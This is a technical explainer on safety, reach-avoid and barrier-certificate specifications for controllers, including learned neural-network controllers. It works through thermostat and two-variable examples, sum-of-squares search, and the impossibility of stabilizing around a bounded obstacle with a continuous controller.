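# Non-Lyapunovian safety specifications for learned control policies

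## Stability, safety and what a certificate proves

Control theory deals with systems that someone can steer, such as a heated room, a car or a spacecraft. Its best-known method of proof uses a Lyapunov function to show that a steered system settles at a rest point. Many safety requirements are of a different kind. For example, a car must never touch the car in front, and a spacecraft must reach its dock without hitting anything on the way. "Non-Lyapunovian" is a descriptive label for such requirements, not an established term. The terms used in the literature are safety, invariance and reach-avoid specifications, where a specification is a precise statement of which behaviours of the system are acceptable.

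### The closed loop

The state x of a system is the list of numbers needed, along with future inputs, to predict how the system will evolve. The input u is what the engineer can set. A control policy, or controller, is a rule π that maps the state to the input. In continuous time the system obeys dx/dt = f(x, u), and substituting the policy for the input gives dx/dt = f(x, π(x)). This combination of system and controller is called the closed loop, and its state alone determines what happens next, apart from disturbances. A trajectory is the path the state follows from a given start.

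In a room with a thermostat, for example, the state x is the temperature and the input u is the heat. Say it is 5 °C outside, the room loses 0.1 degrees an hour for every degree of difference from the outdoor air, and the heater adds u degrees an hour. The policy π(x) = 1.6 + 0.4(21 − x) then gives dx/dt = −0.5(x − 21), so the rest point, where the state stops changing, is 21 °C. If a digital thermostat reads the temperature every six minutes and holds the heat constant in between, the closed loop is in discrete time, x(k+1) = f(x(k), π(x(k))), where f now gives the next state. The gap to 21 °C then shrinks by about 5% per reading.

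### Lyapunov functions

A rest point p is Lyapunov stable if for every distance ε > 0 there is a distance δ > 0 such that every trajectory starting within δ of p stays within ε of it forever. It is asymptotically stable if, in addition, all trajectories from some neighbourhood of p converge to p. A trajectory can converge to p without ever reaching it. According to the equation, a room that starts at 18 °C comes within one degree of its 21 °C target after 2 ln 3 ≈ 2.2 hours but never reaches exactly 21 °C.

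For most nonlinear systems nobody can solve the equation and read the answer off. Aleksandr Lyapunov, in a thesis of 1892, found a way around this. He looked for a function V of the state that behaves like the energy of a system with friction. On a region D around p it has to satisfy three conditions:

- V(p) = 0;
- V(x) > 0 for every other x in D;
- dV/dt = ∇V(x) · f(x, π(x)) < 0 for every other x in D.

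The last formula follows from the chain rule, and we can compute it from the right-hand side of the equation without solving the equation. In discrete time the condition becomes V(x(k+1)) < V(x(k)). For the room, V(x) = (x − 21)² works because dV/dt = 2(x − 21) · (−0.5)(x − 21) = −(x − 21)².

A Lyapunov function can also show that trajectories stay within a set. The sublevel set at c contains all states with V(x) ≤ c. Suppose that this set lies inside D and that a trajectory starts in it and later leaves. V changes continuously along the trajectory, so at some moment V must equal c and exceed it immediately afterwards. But dV/dt is negative at that moment, so V must be falling, which is a contradiction. No trajectory can therefore leave the set, and such a set is called forward invariant. In the room example, the sublevel set at c = 9 is the band from 18 to 24 °C.

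The proviso about D matters because taking c = 25 would extend the band to 26 °C. Above 25 °C the policy's output is a negative amount of heat, which no heater can deliver, so the calculation no longer describes the room. Discrete time requires one more check, because a state can jump past the edge of D in a single step.

### The other specifications

*A general framework for verification and control of dynamical models* (Edwards, Peruffo and Abate, 2025) expresses stability and related properties in one scheme with four sets. Trajectories start in the initial set I, must avoid the unsafe set U, and must reach the goal set G and then remain in the final set F. U and F do not overlap, and G lies inside F. In the table, time starts at 0, and the room has I = 18 to 24 °C, U = temperatures below 15 °C, G = 20 to 22 °C and F = 19 to 23 °C.

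| Specification | Logical form | In the room |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stability | there is an I such that for all x(0) in I there is a T (possibly infinite) with x(t) = p for all t ≥ T | It settles at 21 °C |
| Safety | for all x(0) in I and all t ≥ 0: x(t) is not in U | It never drops below 15 °C |
| Invariance of a set S | for all x(0) in S and all t ≥ 0: x(t) is in S | Once between 18 and 24 °C, always there |
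| Reachability | for all x(0) in I there is a finite T with x(T) in G | It gets to between 20 and 22 °C |
| Reach-avoid | as reachability, and x(t) is not in U for all t from 0 to T | It gets there without dropping below 15 °C first |
| Reach-avoid-stay | as reach-avoid, and x(t) is in F for all t ≥ T | It then also keeps between 19 and 23 °C |

Stability differs from the other specifications in three ways. Its formula contains no unsafe set, so a trajectory may pass through any state on its way to p. It requires convergence to a single point, possibly after infinite time, whereas the reach specifications require reaching a region in finite time. It also guarantees only that some starting region I exists, of unspecified size, while an engineer with a safety requirement has usually fixed the starting states beforehand. Edwards and colleagues remove this last difference with what they call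 a region-of-attraction certificate, for which the engineer specifies I and shows that it fits inside a sublevel set on which the Lyapunov conditions hold. This certificate still does not account for an unsafe set.

Their formula for stability leaves out the ε and δ of the classical definition, the part that most resembles a safety requirement, though only weakly. Given any ε, Lyapunov stability guarantees that some δ exists, but that δ may be tiny. A safety specification fixes both the starting states and the forbidden ones, so a stable system can still violate it.

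Reach-avoid (some papers write "reach-while-avoid") applies only until time T. As Edwards and colleagues stress, a trajectory that has reached the goal may then leave it, enter the unsafe set and still satisfy the specification. Reach-avoid-stay rules this out. In the stricter version, which is common in the literature, F equals G, so the trajectory must stay in the goal itself. Edwards and colleagues also describe a looser version in which the engineer chooses only F, and the proof establishes that F contains a goal set whose size is not known in advance. They classify these specifications by three labels: avoid, arrive and remain. Stability has arrive and remain, safety has only avoid, reach-avoid has avoid and arrive, and reach-avoid-stay has all three.

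### Safety and liveness

Computer scientists divide the same list more coarsely, into safety properties, which require that nothing bad ever happens, and liveness properties, which require that something good eventually happens. A finite record can prove that a safety property has been violated, but it can't do so for a liveness property. If the thermostat logs 14.9 °C at three in the morning, the room has violated its safety specification, whatever happens later. But if the room has not yet reached 20 °C, it may still get there tomorrow, so the log doesn't refute the claim that it eventually will.

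Reachability is a simple liveness property, because a finite log of a trajectory reaching its target proves that the trajectory satisfies it. If there is a deadline, a finite log can also prove failure. No finite log can prove or disprove harder liveness properties, such as returning to a charging station infinitely often, and Edwards and colleagues do not address them.

Safety and liveness need different arguments. To prove safety, it is enough to find a set that contains the starting states, excludes the unsafe ones, and that no trajectory leaves. Proving liveness requires a quantity that keeps decreasing until the trajectory reaches its target. A Lyapunov function partly serves both purposes, because trajectories cannot leave its sublevel sets and its decrease shows progress, so researchers keep extending it to other specifications.

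Whether Lyapunov-type functions can cover safety specifications depends on how broadly "Lyapunov function" is defined. The strict definition requires a rest point and a decrease everywhere else. It does not refer to the unsafe set, so any safety guarantee is a by-product of where a sublevel set happens to lie. A looser definition can include barrier certificates, which need no rest point, only a level that trajectories cannot cross. Some authors merge both sets of conditions into a single "Lyapunov-barrier" function; Edwards and colleagues keep two separate functions because a computer finds those more easily. The term is used even more broadly in some work, and *Certifying Stability of Reinforcement Learning Policies using Generalized Lyapunov Functions* (2025) reviews a "Lyapunov-based" method from 2018 that aims to keep a learning system within its constraints during training. The neutral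 word for all of these is certificate, meaning a function of the state whose checkable properties imply that a specification holds.

A valid certificate proves that the specification holds, but a failed search for one doesn't show whether it does, even though converse theorems guarantee that a certificate exists for some specifications when they hold. Edwards and colleagues ran each of their benchmarks ten times with different random starting weights. On one benchmark, which required a region of attraction covering two separate patches of starting states, the program found a certificate in five runs and none in the other five. The five successes prove that the specification holds, but someone who had seen only the failures couldn't have known that.

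### When the controller is a neural network

An engineer can understand the thermostat's policy by reading it. A learned controller is usually a neural network, a function that passes the state through several layers, each of which computes weighted sums and applies a simple nonlinear function to them. Training sets the weights, often by reinforcement learning, in which the program tries actions and adjusts towards those that score higher. The resulting controller may work very well, but an engineer can infer little about its behaviour from its thousands of weights.

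Testing a learned controller can miss dangerous behavior between the tested states. Six trial runs of the digital thermostat, each five hours long at ten readings an hour, visit only about 300 of the infinitely many possible temperatures. We could add three units to the network that together compute max(0, x − a) − 2 max(0, x − b) + max(0, x − c), with b midway between a and c. This sum is zero except between a and c, where it forms a spike that the outgoing weight can make arbitrarily tall. If we place the spike in a gap a thousandth of a degree wide that no trial run visited, every test result stays the same, but a room that lands in the gap gets full heat for six minutes. More tests usefully reduce the chance of such an accident under the test conditions, but they prove nothing about the states in between. Such a proof requires a bound on how much the network can vary between samples,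 and computing that bound is already a form of verification. Sampling also becomes impractical with more dimensions, since ten values for each of twelve state variables give a trillion starting states.

A neural-network verifier takes a network, a set of inputs and a claim about the outputs, and it either proves the claim for every input in the set, finds a counterexample, or stops without an answer. One common method starts from the range of each input, for instance 18 to 24 °C, and computes a lower and an upper bound for every unit, layer by layer. If the output bounds satisfy the claim, the proof is finished. If they are too loose, the verifier splits the input set and tries again on each piece.

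Solvers for satisfiability modulo theories (SMT), which search for values that make a logical formula true, instead look for a violation of the property. Edwards and colleagues give a toy network, g(x) = tanh(2 − 2x) − 3 tanh(1 − x) + 3/2, and ask for an x ≥ 0 at which g is negative. The solver reports that there is none. Because such a solver is sound, meaning that it never reports "none" when a solution exists, this proves that g is nowhere negative for x ≥ 0. If the region included x = −1, that point would be a counterexample, since g(−1) is about −0.39.

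On its own this covers one pass through the network, whereas a closed loop runs the network indefinitely. The claim that every trajectory settles concerns infinitely many steps, but a certificate lets a verifier check a condition on a single step instead, namely that V(f(x, π(x))) < V(x) for every x in this region except p. The certificate may itself be a neural network. Edwards and colleagues train one program to propose a certificate and, where needed, a controller, and pass the proposal to an SMT solver. Any counterexample is added to the training data, and the process repeats until the solver finds no violation or the program reaches its limit, usually 25 rounds.

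Edwards and colleagues acknowledge that SMT solving over nonlinear formulas does not in general scale to higher dimensions. On a safety benchmark with eight state variables, finding a certificate of ten neurons took 52 seconds on average and succeeded in seven runs out of ten. They suggest specialised neural network verifiers as one possible solution. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes the latest round of an annual contest for these verifiers, in which the organisers ran all tools themselves on standard hardware. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that the previous year's round had eight teams and 16 regular benchmarks.

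Even a flawless proof covers only the model's equations, f. If someone leaves a window open, the room loses heat faster than the model allows for, and the certificate no longer applies to the room.

AI safety researchers care about this because one of their most ambitious proposals depends on it. David "davidad" Dalrymple wants to build a formal model of the world, train a policy inside the model and prove that the policy meets a list of formal requirements. Most of these requirements are prohibitions, as Kolly and Segerie explain in *Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment*, so they resemble the safety row of the table far more than the stability row. ARIA, a British research funding agency, is providing £59m for a programme that grew out of the idea. In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's May 2026 thesis, Ammann calls Lyapunov functions "the canonical example" of a compact proof object and hopes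 that learned versions will work for systems for which nobody could write one by hand.

The programme has moved away from using controllers as its main demonstration. Nora Ammann has taken over as director, and Dalrymple is now technical advisor. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, the applied work will now focus mainly on cybersecurity, and a planned second call for cyber-physical applications, in which trained controllers would have controlled real machinery, will not go ahead. Theoretical work continues, and ARIA's *Funded projects* page still lists as active an Oxford project on the formal certification of AI agents and a Birmingham project on certificates for systems with randomness.

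## A stable system that crosses a safety limit

A stability proof establishes where a system ends up and leaves a good deal open about how it gets there. Take the following system, made up for illustration, with two state variables:

- dx₁/dt = −x₁ + 10x₂
- dx₂/dt = −x₂

Each variable decays towards zero on its own, but a positive x₂ also pushes x₁ upwards. The solution starting from (0, 1) is x₁ = 10t·e^(−t) and x₂ = e^(−t). Differentiating x₁ gives 10e^(−t) − 10t·e^(−t), which equals 10x₂ − x₁, so the solution satisfies the equation for x₁.

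The rest point (0, 0) is globally exponentially stable, meaning that there are positive constants K and λ such that, from any initial state, the distance to the rest point is at most K·e^(−λt) times the initial distance. Engineers rarely get a stronger stability result, but x₁ still climbs from 0 to 10/e ≈ 3.68 at t = 1 before falling. If every state with x₁ ≥ 3 is unsafe, the trajectory enters the unsafe set at t ≈ 0.49 and leaves at t ≈ 1.78. The definition allows this because K can be arbitrarily large. Here the distance to the rest point grows from 1 to about 3.7, so K must be at least about 3.7.

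In *The Lyapunov Neural Network*, Richards, Berkenkamp and Krause (2018) call a set of states safe if trajectories stay within it and converge to a rest point. By that definition the whole plane is safe here, including the part beyond x₁ = 3. The definition suits their purpose of letting a learning robot explore only states from which it can recover, but it does not refer to forbidden states.

### A limit that no quadratic function can prove

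Now move the limit to x₁ = 4. The trajectory stays below it with about 0.32 to spare, and the obvious way to prove this is to find a Lyapunov function with a sublevel set that contains the start and no state with x₁ ≥ 4. For linear systems the usual candidate is a quadratic function. After scaling, every quadratic candidate has the form

V(x) = x₁² + 2b·x₁x₂ + c·x₂².

Its derivative along trajectories is

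dV/dt = 2(x₁ + b·x₂)(−x₁ + 10x₂) − 2(b·x₁ + c·x₂)x₂ = −2[x₁² − (10 − 2b)x₁x₂ + (c − 10b)x₂²].

For V to decrease everywhere except at the rest point, the bracket must be positive everywhere else. Completing the square turns it into

(x₁ − (5 − b)x₂)² + (c − 10b − (5 − b)²)x₂²,

so the coefficient of the last term has to be positive. Since (5 − b)² = 25 − 10b + b², this means c > 25 + b².

At the start, V(0, 1) = c, so a sublevel set that contains the start contains every state with V ≤ c. One such state is (√c, 0), where V = x₁² = c. Since √c is greater than √(25 + b²), which is at least 5, the sublevel set extends past x₁ = 5, well into the unsafe set, whatever b and c are. A quadratic function can prove any limit above 5 (with b = 0 and c slightly over 25), but the true peak is 3.68. For a limit of 4 or 4.5, the trajectory is safe but no quadratic Lyapunov function can prove it. Richards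 and colleagues describe the same difficulty for regions of attraction as a mismatch of shapes, since the sublevel sets of a quadratic function are ellipses and the region to be certified usually is not an ellipse.

### Barrier certificates

A proof of safety needs less than a Lyapunov function provides. Let X be the region in which we consider the system's trajectories. A barrier certificate is a function B on X with three properties:

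- B(x) ≤ 0 at every starting state;
- B(x) > 0 at every unsafe state;
- B cannot rise through zero along a trajectory. It is enough that dB/dt ≤ 0 everywhere in X, or that dB/dt < 0 wherever B(x) = 0.

As with V, the chain rule gives dB/dt = ∇B(x) · f(x, π(x)).

To prove that these conditions suffice, suppose that a trajectory in X begins at a starting state and is in the unsafe set at time T. Then B is at most 0 at the beginning and positive at T. If dB/dt ≤ 0 everywhere, B cannot have increased, which is a contradiction. If we know only that dB/dt < 0 where B = 0, let s be the last time before T at which B = 0, which exists because B changes continuously. B is positive immediately after s, so its derivative at s cannot be negative, which contradicts the condition.

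This argument does not use a rest point. In *Safety Functionals for Time Delay Systems*, Orosz and Ames point out that a barrier certificate is less demanding than a Lyapunov function because it need not be positive away from some point, and only one of its level sets has to confine trajectories. They also note that a Lyapunov function V always gives a barrier certificate, which in the present notation is B = V − c. The quadratic attempt above was a search for a barrier certificate of this form.

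For the example with the limit at x₁ = 4, let X be the quadrant x₁ ≥ 0, x₂ > 0 and take

B(x) = x₂·exp(x₁/(10x₂)) − 1.

No trajectory leaves X, because x₂ decays without ever reaching zero, and on the edge x₁ = 0 the term 10x₂ pushes x₁ upwards. Along a trajectory, the derivative of x₁/x₂ is ((−x₁ + 10x₂)x₂ + x₁x₂)/x₂² = 10. The exponential therefore grows by a factor e^t while x₂ shrinks by a factor e^(−t), so their product stays constant and dB/dt = 0. At the start, B(0, 1) = 0. Where x₁ ≥ 4, B is at least x₂·exp(0.4/x₂) − 1, which has its minimum of 0.4e − 1 ≈ 0.087 at x₂ = 0.4. All three conditions hold, so the trajectory never reaches x₁ = 4. With a general limit L in place of 4, the minimum becomes L·e/10 − 1, which is positive exactly when L > 10/e. The same function therefore proves safety for every limit that the trajectory stays below.

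A Lyapunov function can prove the limit of 4 too, provided that it isn't quadratic. For a state x, follow the trajectory from x and let V(x) be the largest value that

e^(t/20) · max(|x₁(t)|/3.9, |x₂(t)|)

takes at any time t ≥ 0. Moving along the trajectory for a time s removes the first stretch from consideration and reduces the weight on the rest by e^(−s/20), so V falls by at least that factor. At the start V is 1, and V ≤ 1 forces |x₁| ≤ 3.9. This V has corners, so we check its decrease along trajectories directly and not through the gradient. The trouble above therefore lay in the quadratic form and not in Lyapunov's idea. Both of these functions came out of the known solution, though, and for most systems there is no such help, even where theorems of the kind discussed in the next section guarantee that a certificate exists.

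### Safety without a rest point

Some safe systems have no equilibrium to be stable about. Consider dx₁/dt = 1 and dx₂/dt = 0, which could describe a car driving along a straight lane at constant speed, with x₂ as its sideways offset. The car starts with |x₂| ≤ 0.5, and states with |x₂| ≥ 1 are unsafe. The car stays safe because its offset never changes. The function B(x) = x₂² − 0.25 proves this, since B is at most 0 on the starting states and at least 0.75 on the unsafe ones, and dB/dt = 2x₂ · 0 = 0. But dx₁/dt is never zero, so the system has no equilibrium. Even if we drop x₁ and consider only the offset, asymptotic stability still fails, because every offset is an equilibrium and none attracts its neighbours.

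*HHLPy* (2022), which describes a verification tool for systems that mix continuous motion with discrete switches, has an example in which the state grows to infinity in finite time. The system is dx/dt = x³ + x⁴, and the claim is that x³ > 5, once true, stays true. Where x³ = 5, the derivative of x³ is 3x²(x³ + x⁴), which is positive, so x³ cannot fall back through 5. Because x grows faster than it would under x⁴ alone, it goes to infinity in less than 1/15 of a time unit. The proof holds for as long as the solution exists.

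Learned controllers show a milder form of the same separation. In *Learning Safe Neural Network Controllers with Barrier Certificates*, Zhao, Zeng and colleagues (2020) trained a small network to steer a car at constant speed along a straight path, modelling only its sideways distance from the path and its heading error. The car starts within 1 unit of the path with a heading error of at most π/16, and it must stay within 5 units with a heading error of at most π/2. Across their experiments, the learned controllers usually kept to the safety limits but could be poor on stability, because the barrier conditions did not require the system to settle. The researchers responded by adding a stability term to the training objective, among other measures.

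### Where the condition came from, and its variants

The method comes from *Safety Verification of Hybrid Systems Using Barrier Certificates*, a 2004 conference paper by Prajna and Jadbabaie. Prajna had used similar functions a year earlier to validate nonlinear models. His motive, according to his 2005 thesis, *Optimization-Based Methods for Nonlinear and Hybrid Systems Verification*, was that control theory's many proof techniques targeted stability and the size of signals, and did not apply directly to safety or reachability.

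The main theorem of the 2004 paper requires only that dB/dt ≤ 0 where B = 0, which Prajna shows in the thesis is too weak to guarantee safety. Let dx/dt = 1, let trajectories start at x ≤ −1, and let x ≥ 1 be unsafe. The function B = x³ is negative on the initial set and positive on the unsafe set, as required. B is zero only at x = 0, where its derivative 3x² is also zero, so the condition holds. The state still moves through zero into the unsafe set. The gradient of B vanishes at x = 0, so dB/dt is zero there whichever way the state moves.

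Requiring B to have a nonzero gradient wherever B = 0 fixes this, as long as f is locally Lipschitz, meaning that near any state f changes at most in proportion to the change in the state. The thesis includes another counterexample in which f is not locally Lipschitz. For dx/dt = x^(1/3), a trajectory that starts at 0 can stay there or leave along x = (2t/3)^(3/2). B = x satisfies the remaining conditions even though the trajectory that leaves reaches x = 1 at t = 1.5.

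Later authors have varied the condition further, and the main versions compare as follows.

| Condition | Where it must hold | Further requirement | Do the certificates form a convex set? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| dB/dt ≤ 0 | everywhere in X | none | yes |
| dB/dt ≤ λB, with λ fixed | everywhere in X | none | yes |
| dB/dt ≤ ψ(B), with ψ fixed | everywhere in X | solutions of dθ/dt = ψ(θ) that start at or below 0 stay there | depends on ψ |
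| dB/dt < 0 | where B = 0 | none | no |
| dB/dt ≤ 0 | where B = 0 | ∇B is nonzero there, f is locally Lipschitz | no |

If any weighted average of two certificates is also a certificate, a computer can search for one using convex optimisation, which doesn't get stuck at solutions that are only locally best. But this convexity requires a condition on every state, which rules out many functions that would also prove safety. Prajna expects the boundary conditions to prove more with polynomials of the same degree.

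The version with λ, dB/dt ≤ λB, is a compromise. It works because B can never exceed B(x(0))·e^(λt), which is not positive. With λ below zero, B may rise while it is negative, as long as it levels off on the way to zero. *Exponential-Condition-Based Barrier Certificate Generation for Safety Verification of Hybrid Systems* (2013) presents this as less conservative than dB/dt ≤ 0. That is true inside the safe region, but where B is positive the λ version requires B to fall faster than dB/dt ≤ 0 does, so neither condition strictly contains the other. *Barrier Certificates Revisited* (Dai, Gan and colleagues, 2013) replaces λB with a general function ψ(B) and proposes ψ(B) = αB + βB² with α < 0. A positive β gives B more freedom on both sides of zero, though hardly any close to it.

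The strict boundary condition can fail even when a system is safe. Orosz and Ames use the example dx/dt = −x + x³, where no trajectory leaves the interval from −1 to 1. Both endpoints are rest points, so for B = x² − 1, dB/dt is zero on the boundary and the strict condition fails. The version that requires a nonzero gradient succeeds, since the gradient of B is −2 at x = −1 and 2 at x = 1.

For a controller that acts in discrete steps, the global condition becomes B(x(k+1)) ≤ B(x(k)), but none of the boundary conditions carries over, because B can jump from negative to positive without ever being zero. *LLM2Cert* (2026), which concerns certificates that language models propose and formal tools check, accordingly defines a single rate of change for certificates, given by the gradient formula in continuous time and the difference over one step in discrete time.

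### Searching for polynomial certificates

Prajna and Jadbabaie also showed how to find B automatically. If f and B are polynomials and polynomial inequalities describe all the sets, each barrier condition requires some polynomial to be nonnegative on some set. Testing this is NP-hard, so no known algorithm does it efficiently in all cases. Sum-of-squares programming uses an easier test, which is whether a polynomial p equals a sum of squares of other polynomials and is therefore never negative. This holds exactly when p(x) = Z(x)ᵀQZ(x), where Z(x) is a vector of monomials such as x₁ or x₁x₂, and Q is a symmetric matrix without negative eigenvalues. Comparing coefficients gives linear equations for the entries of Q, so finding Q is a semidefinite program, a standard convex problem for which good solvers exist.

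The method uses a multiplier to impose a condition only on a given set. If the starting states are those with g(x) ≥ 0, the program searches for a sum-of-squares polynomial σ such that −B − σg is also a sum of squares. Because σg is at least 0 on the starting set, −B must be at least 0 there too. The method handles the unsafe set and the condition on dB/dt the same way, with a small positive margin to keep B above zero on the unsafe set. The user picks a maximum degree for B, and the solver finds all the coefficients together. If it fails, the user can raise the degree.

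This works in one step if dB/dt ≤ 0 is required everywhere, because the unknown coefficients then enter linearly. The strict boundary condition multiplies B by another unknown polynomial, which makes the problem nonconvex. Prajna therefore alternates between solving for B with the multiplier fixed and solving for the multiplier with B fixed. In a test with three continuous variables and a controller that switches on and off, the first pass, with the multiplier set to zero, proved safety for disturbances of up to 0.005. The second pass raised this to 0.625, and the third reached the target of 1. In other cases the procedure may get stuck at a local optimum.

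One of the thesis's worked examples is small enough to check by hand:

- dx₁/dt = x₂
- dx₂/dt = −x₁ + x₁³/3 − x₂

The origin is a stable rest point, and there are two unstable ones at (√3, 0) and (−√3, 0). Trajectories start in a disc of radius 0.5 around (1.5, 0) and must avoid a disc of radius 0.4 around (−1, −1). The starting disc contains (√3, 0), and a trajectory that begins there remains there forever. Since that start never leads to the origin, no Lyapunov function for the origin, quadratic or otherwise, can cover the starting set. Following the trajectories forward for a finite time doesn't settle the matter either, because those that begin near the unstable point can take arbitrarily long to move away. The barrier certificate in the thesis is

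B(x) = −13 + 7x₁² + 16x₂² − 6x₁²x₂² − (7/6)x₁⁴ − 3x₁x₂³ + 12x₁x₂ − 4x₁³x₂.

It is about −3.2 at the centre of the starting disc and 7.8 at the centre of the unsafe one. Prajna gives the matrix Q for −dB/dt. Written out as squares, with w = x₁ − x₁²x₂/2 − x₁³/3, it amounts to

−dB/dt = 12(w + (5/4)x₂)² + (5/4)x₂² + 3x₂²(x₂ + x₁/2)² + (21/4)x₁²x₂².

Anyone can multiply this out to confirm that B never increases, without trusting the solver. This is worth doing because semidefinite solvers work with rounded numbers. Dai and colleagues warn that numerical error can produce a "certificate" that violates the conditions, and they add a symbolic check to catch this.

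The search can also miss certificates that exist. Some nonnegative polynomials are not sums of squares, and unbounded sets can cause further misses. *On Completeness of SDP-Based Barrier Certificate Synthesis over Unbounded Domains* (2023) gives the example dx/dt = x, with starting states x³ ≥ 0 and unsafe states x ≤ −1. The function B = −x is a valid certificate. To confirm the condition on the starting states, the solver would need x − σ(x)·x³ to be a sum of squares, but for any permitted σ this polynomial has odd degree and so is negative somewhere. Describing the same starting set as x ≥ 0 removes the problem, since x − 1·x = 0 is a sum of squares. The result can therefore depend on how the engineer describes a set.

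### Why neural networks fall outside

Sum-of-squares programming has handled moderately large systems. Prajna cites a NASA life-support system with ten continuous variables and six operating modes. For a fixed polynomial degree, the computation required grows only polynomially with the number of variables. But the closed loop has to be polynomial, and a neural network in the loop makes it non-polynomial.

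The thesis describes two methods that apply to non-polynomial systems in general. The first approximates f by a polynomial and treats the error as a disturbance, which gives a valid proof only if the error is small enough for the system to tolerate. The second introduces new variables. For dx/dt = e^x, setting y = e^x gives dy/dt = y², which is polynomial. This also works for a network with tanh units, because the derivative of tanh is 1 − tanh², but every unit becomes an extra state variable. A two-variable system whose controller has 128 such units becomes a system with 130 variables. The number of monomials up to degree two then grows from 6 to 8,646, and Q has that many rows and columns.

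A network of rectified units, each of which outputs max(0, z), divides the state space into pieces and is linear on each one. In principle, the method could treat each piece as an operating mode. The car controller that Zhao and colleagues trained has five units in one layer, which can divide a plane into at most 16 pieces. A hundred units in a twelve-dimensional space can create more than 10¹⁵ pieces.

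Zhao and colleagues therefore made B a neural network too, instead of a polynomial. They sampled a grid of 256 by 256 states, trained the controller and barrier together until every sampled state satisfied the conditions by a set margin, and then passed both networks to an SMT solver to check the states in between. In *Safe Reach Set Computation via Neural Barrier Certificates*, Abate, Bogomolov and colleagues (2024) used two solvers: Z3, which in their setting handles only polynomial functions, and dReal, which accepts general nonlinear ones. They also trained another network to propose a barrier for each new starting set, so that a vehicle could obtain certificates while driving. After ten hours of training on a laptop, this network raised the share of successful attempts from 78% to 99%. The solver still checks every proposal, so a bad one wastes time but cannot produce a false proof.

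## Reaching a goal with an obstacle in the way

A barrier certificate proves that a trajectory avoids an unsafe region. Most tasks also require reaching a goal, and sometimes no continuous controller can do both, whatever function we use to check it. For example, suppose we can freely choose the velocity of a point in the plane, so that dx/dt = u. The controller must make the origin asymptotically stable and bring the point there from every start outside a round obstacle, without ever letting it touch the obstacle.

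To see why this is impossible, we can place starting points along a closed loop that encircles the obstacle once and let them move simultaneously. If the controller is locally Lipschitz, each trajectory depends continuously on its starting point, so the moving points always form a closed loop. The loop can stretch and fold, but no part of it can cross the obstacle, so it still encircles the obstacle once. If every point settled at the origin, then after some finite time the whole loop would lie in a tiny disc around the origin and could not encircle the obstacle, which is outside that disc. So at least one starting point on the loop never settles at the origin. It lies between the starting points whose trajectories pass the obstacle on the left and those whose trajectories pass it on the right.

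The same holds for every loop around the obstacle, however large, so the starting points from which the controller fails extend outward from the obstacle indefinitely. Tanh and ReLU networks are locally Lipschitz, so training cannot remove the problem. A digital controller that holds its input constant between readings also has this problem, provided that touching the obstacle between readings counts as a violation.

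Reaching the goal is still possible, but staying there is not. Suppose the obstacle has radius 0.8 and centre (2, 0), and let r be the distance from that centre and θ the angle around it. The controller that produces dr/dt = 2 − r and dθ/dt = 1 is continuous outside the obstacle. It sends every trajectory spiralling towards the circle of radius 2, which passes through the origin, and r never falls to 0.8. From any start with r between 0.8 and 3.2, the point comes within 0.1 of the origin in at most 8.8 time units, then leaves and returns on every later lap. The controller therefore satisfies a reach-avoid specification from all those starts, but not a reach-avoid-stay specification.

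### One function for both tasks

Before anyone has fixed the controller, the counterpart of a Lyapunov function is a control Lyapunov function V, for which it is enough that some input makes V decrease at each state other than the rest point. For systems of the form dx/dt = f(x) + g(x)u, a formula due to Eduardo Sontag turns such a function into a controller. Write a = ∇V · f(x) for the rate at which V changes without any input, and b = ∇V · g(x) for the effect of the input on that rate. With a constant γ > 0, the formula is

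u = −b · (a + √(a² + γ|b|⁴)) / |b|² where b ≠ 0, and u = 0 where b = 0.

Substituting this control input gives dV/dt = −√(a² + γ|b|⁴), which is negative. Where b = 0, the input has no effect, and V decreases only if a is negative.

Romdlony and Jayawardhana (2016), in *Stabilization with guaranteed safety using control Lyapunov-Barrier function*, proposed using this formula for stability and safety together, an idea that had appeared in a conference paper, *Uniting Control Lyapunov and Control Barrier Functions*. Their control Lyapunov-barrier function is a single continuously differentiable function W on the whole state space. With U as the unsafe set, it has to meet these conditions:

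- W is bounded below and grows without limit far from the origin;
- W(x) > 0 on U, and W(x) ≤ 0 somewhere;
- at every state outside U except the origin, some input makes W decrease;
- the safe states with W(x) > 0 lie apart from U, so that their closures do not meet.

The last condition covers initial states where W is positive. To reach the unsafe set U from such a state, a trajectory would first have to enter the region where W ≤ 0, which it cannot leave because W decreases. According to the paper's theorem, every trajectory that starts outside U converges to the origin under Sontag's formula and never enters U.

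For a bounded obstacle, this would be the controller that the loop argument rules out. Braun and Kellett, in *On (the existence of) Control Lyapunov Barrier Functions*, proved that the theorem's conclusion can hold only if the unsafe set is unbounded. They take a level set of W large enough to enclose both the obstacle and the origin. Trajectories cross it inwards from all sides, and some pass the obstacle on one side and some on the other, so by continuity at least one trajectory that starts between them does not converge to the origin. In their published reply, *Comment on "Stabilization with guaranteed safety using Control Lyapunov–Barrier Function"* (2020), they add that the examples in the original article do not satisfy its assumptions.

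### A saddle and a pocket behind the obstacle

The original article built W by adding a spike to a bowl, W = V + λB + κ, where V is a control Lyapunov function, B is positive on the obstacle and constant some way outside it, and λ and κ are constants. The article does require W to satisfy the decrease condition, but this is easy to overlook when V and B each satisfy their own. Braun and Kellett test the recipe on dx/dt = −x + u, with two state variables, two inputs and V = |x|². Their obstacle is a rounded square centred at (2, 2), consisting of the states in the box 1 < x₁, x₂ < 3 for which

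s(x) = 1/(1 − (x₁ − 2)²) + 1/(1 − (x₂ − 2)²) < 4.

The spike is B = e^(−s(x)) − e^(−4) inside the box and −e^(−4) outside it, so B is positive exactly on the obstacle. The recipe gives λ = 146,600 and κ = −3.34.

Because the inputs can push in any direction, some input lowers W wherever its gradient is nonzero, and none does where the gradient is zero. W therefore qualifies only if its gradient is nonzero everywhere outside the obstacle except at the origin. Along the diagonal x₁ = x₂, outwards from the obstacle's far corner at about (2.71, 2.71), W first falls as the spike drops away, then rises with the bowl. The gradient is zero where W stops falling, at about (2.93, 2.93). To either side of the diagonal, the spike drops away faster than the bowl rises, so this point is a saddle and W does not qualify.

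Sontag's formula cannot get a state on the diagonal past the saddle. Just beyond the saddle, the uncontrolled motion −x already lowers W, so the formula adds almost nothing and the state moves inwards. Just inside it, moving inwards would raise W, and the formula gives u ≈ 2x, so the state moves outwards with a velocity of about x. As a result, every state that starts on the diagonal beyond x₁ = 3 ends up at the saddle and stays there.

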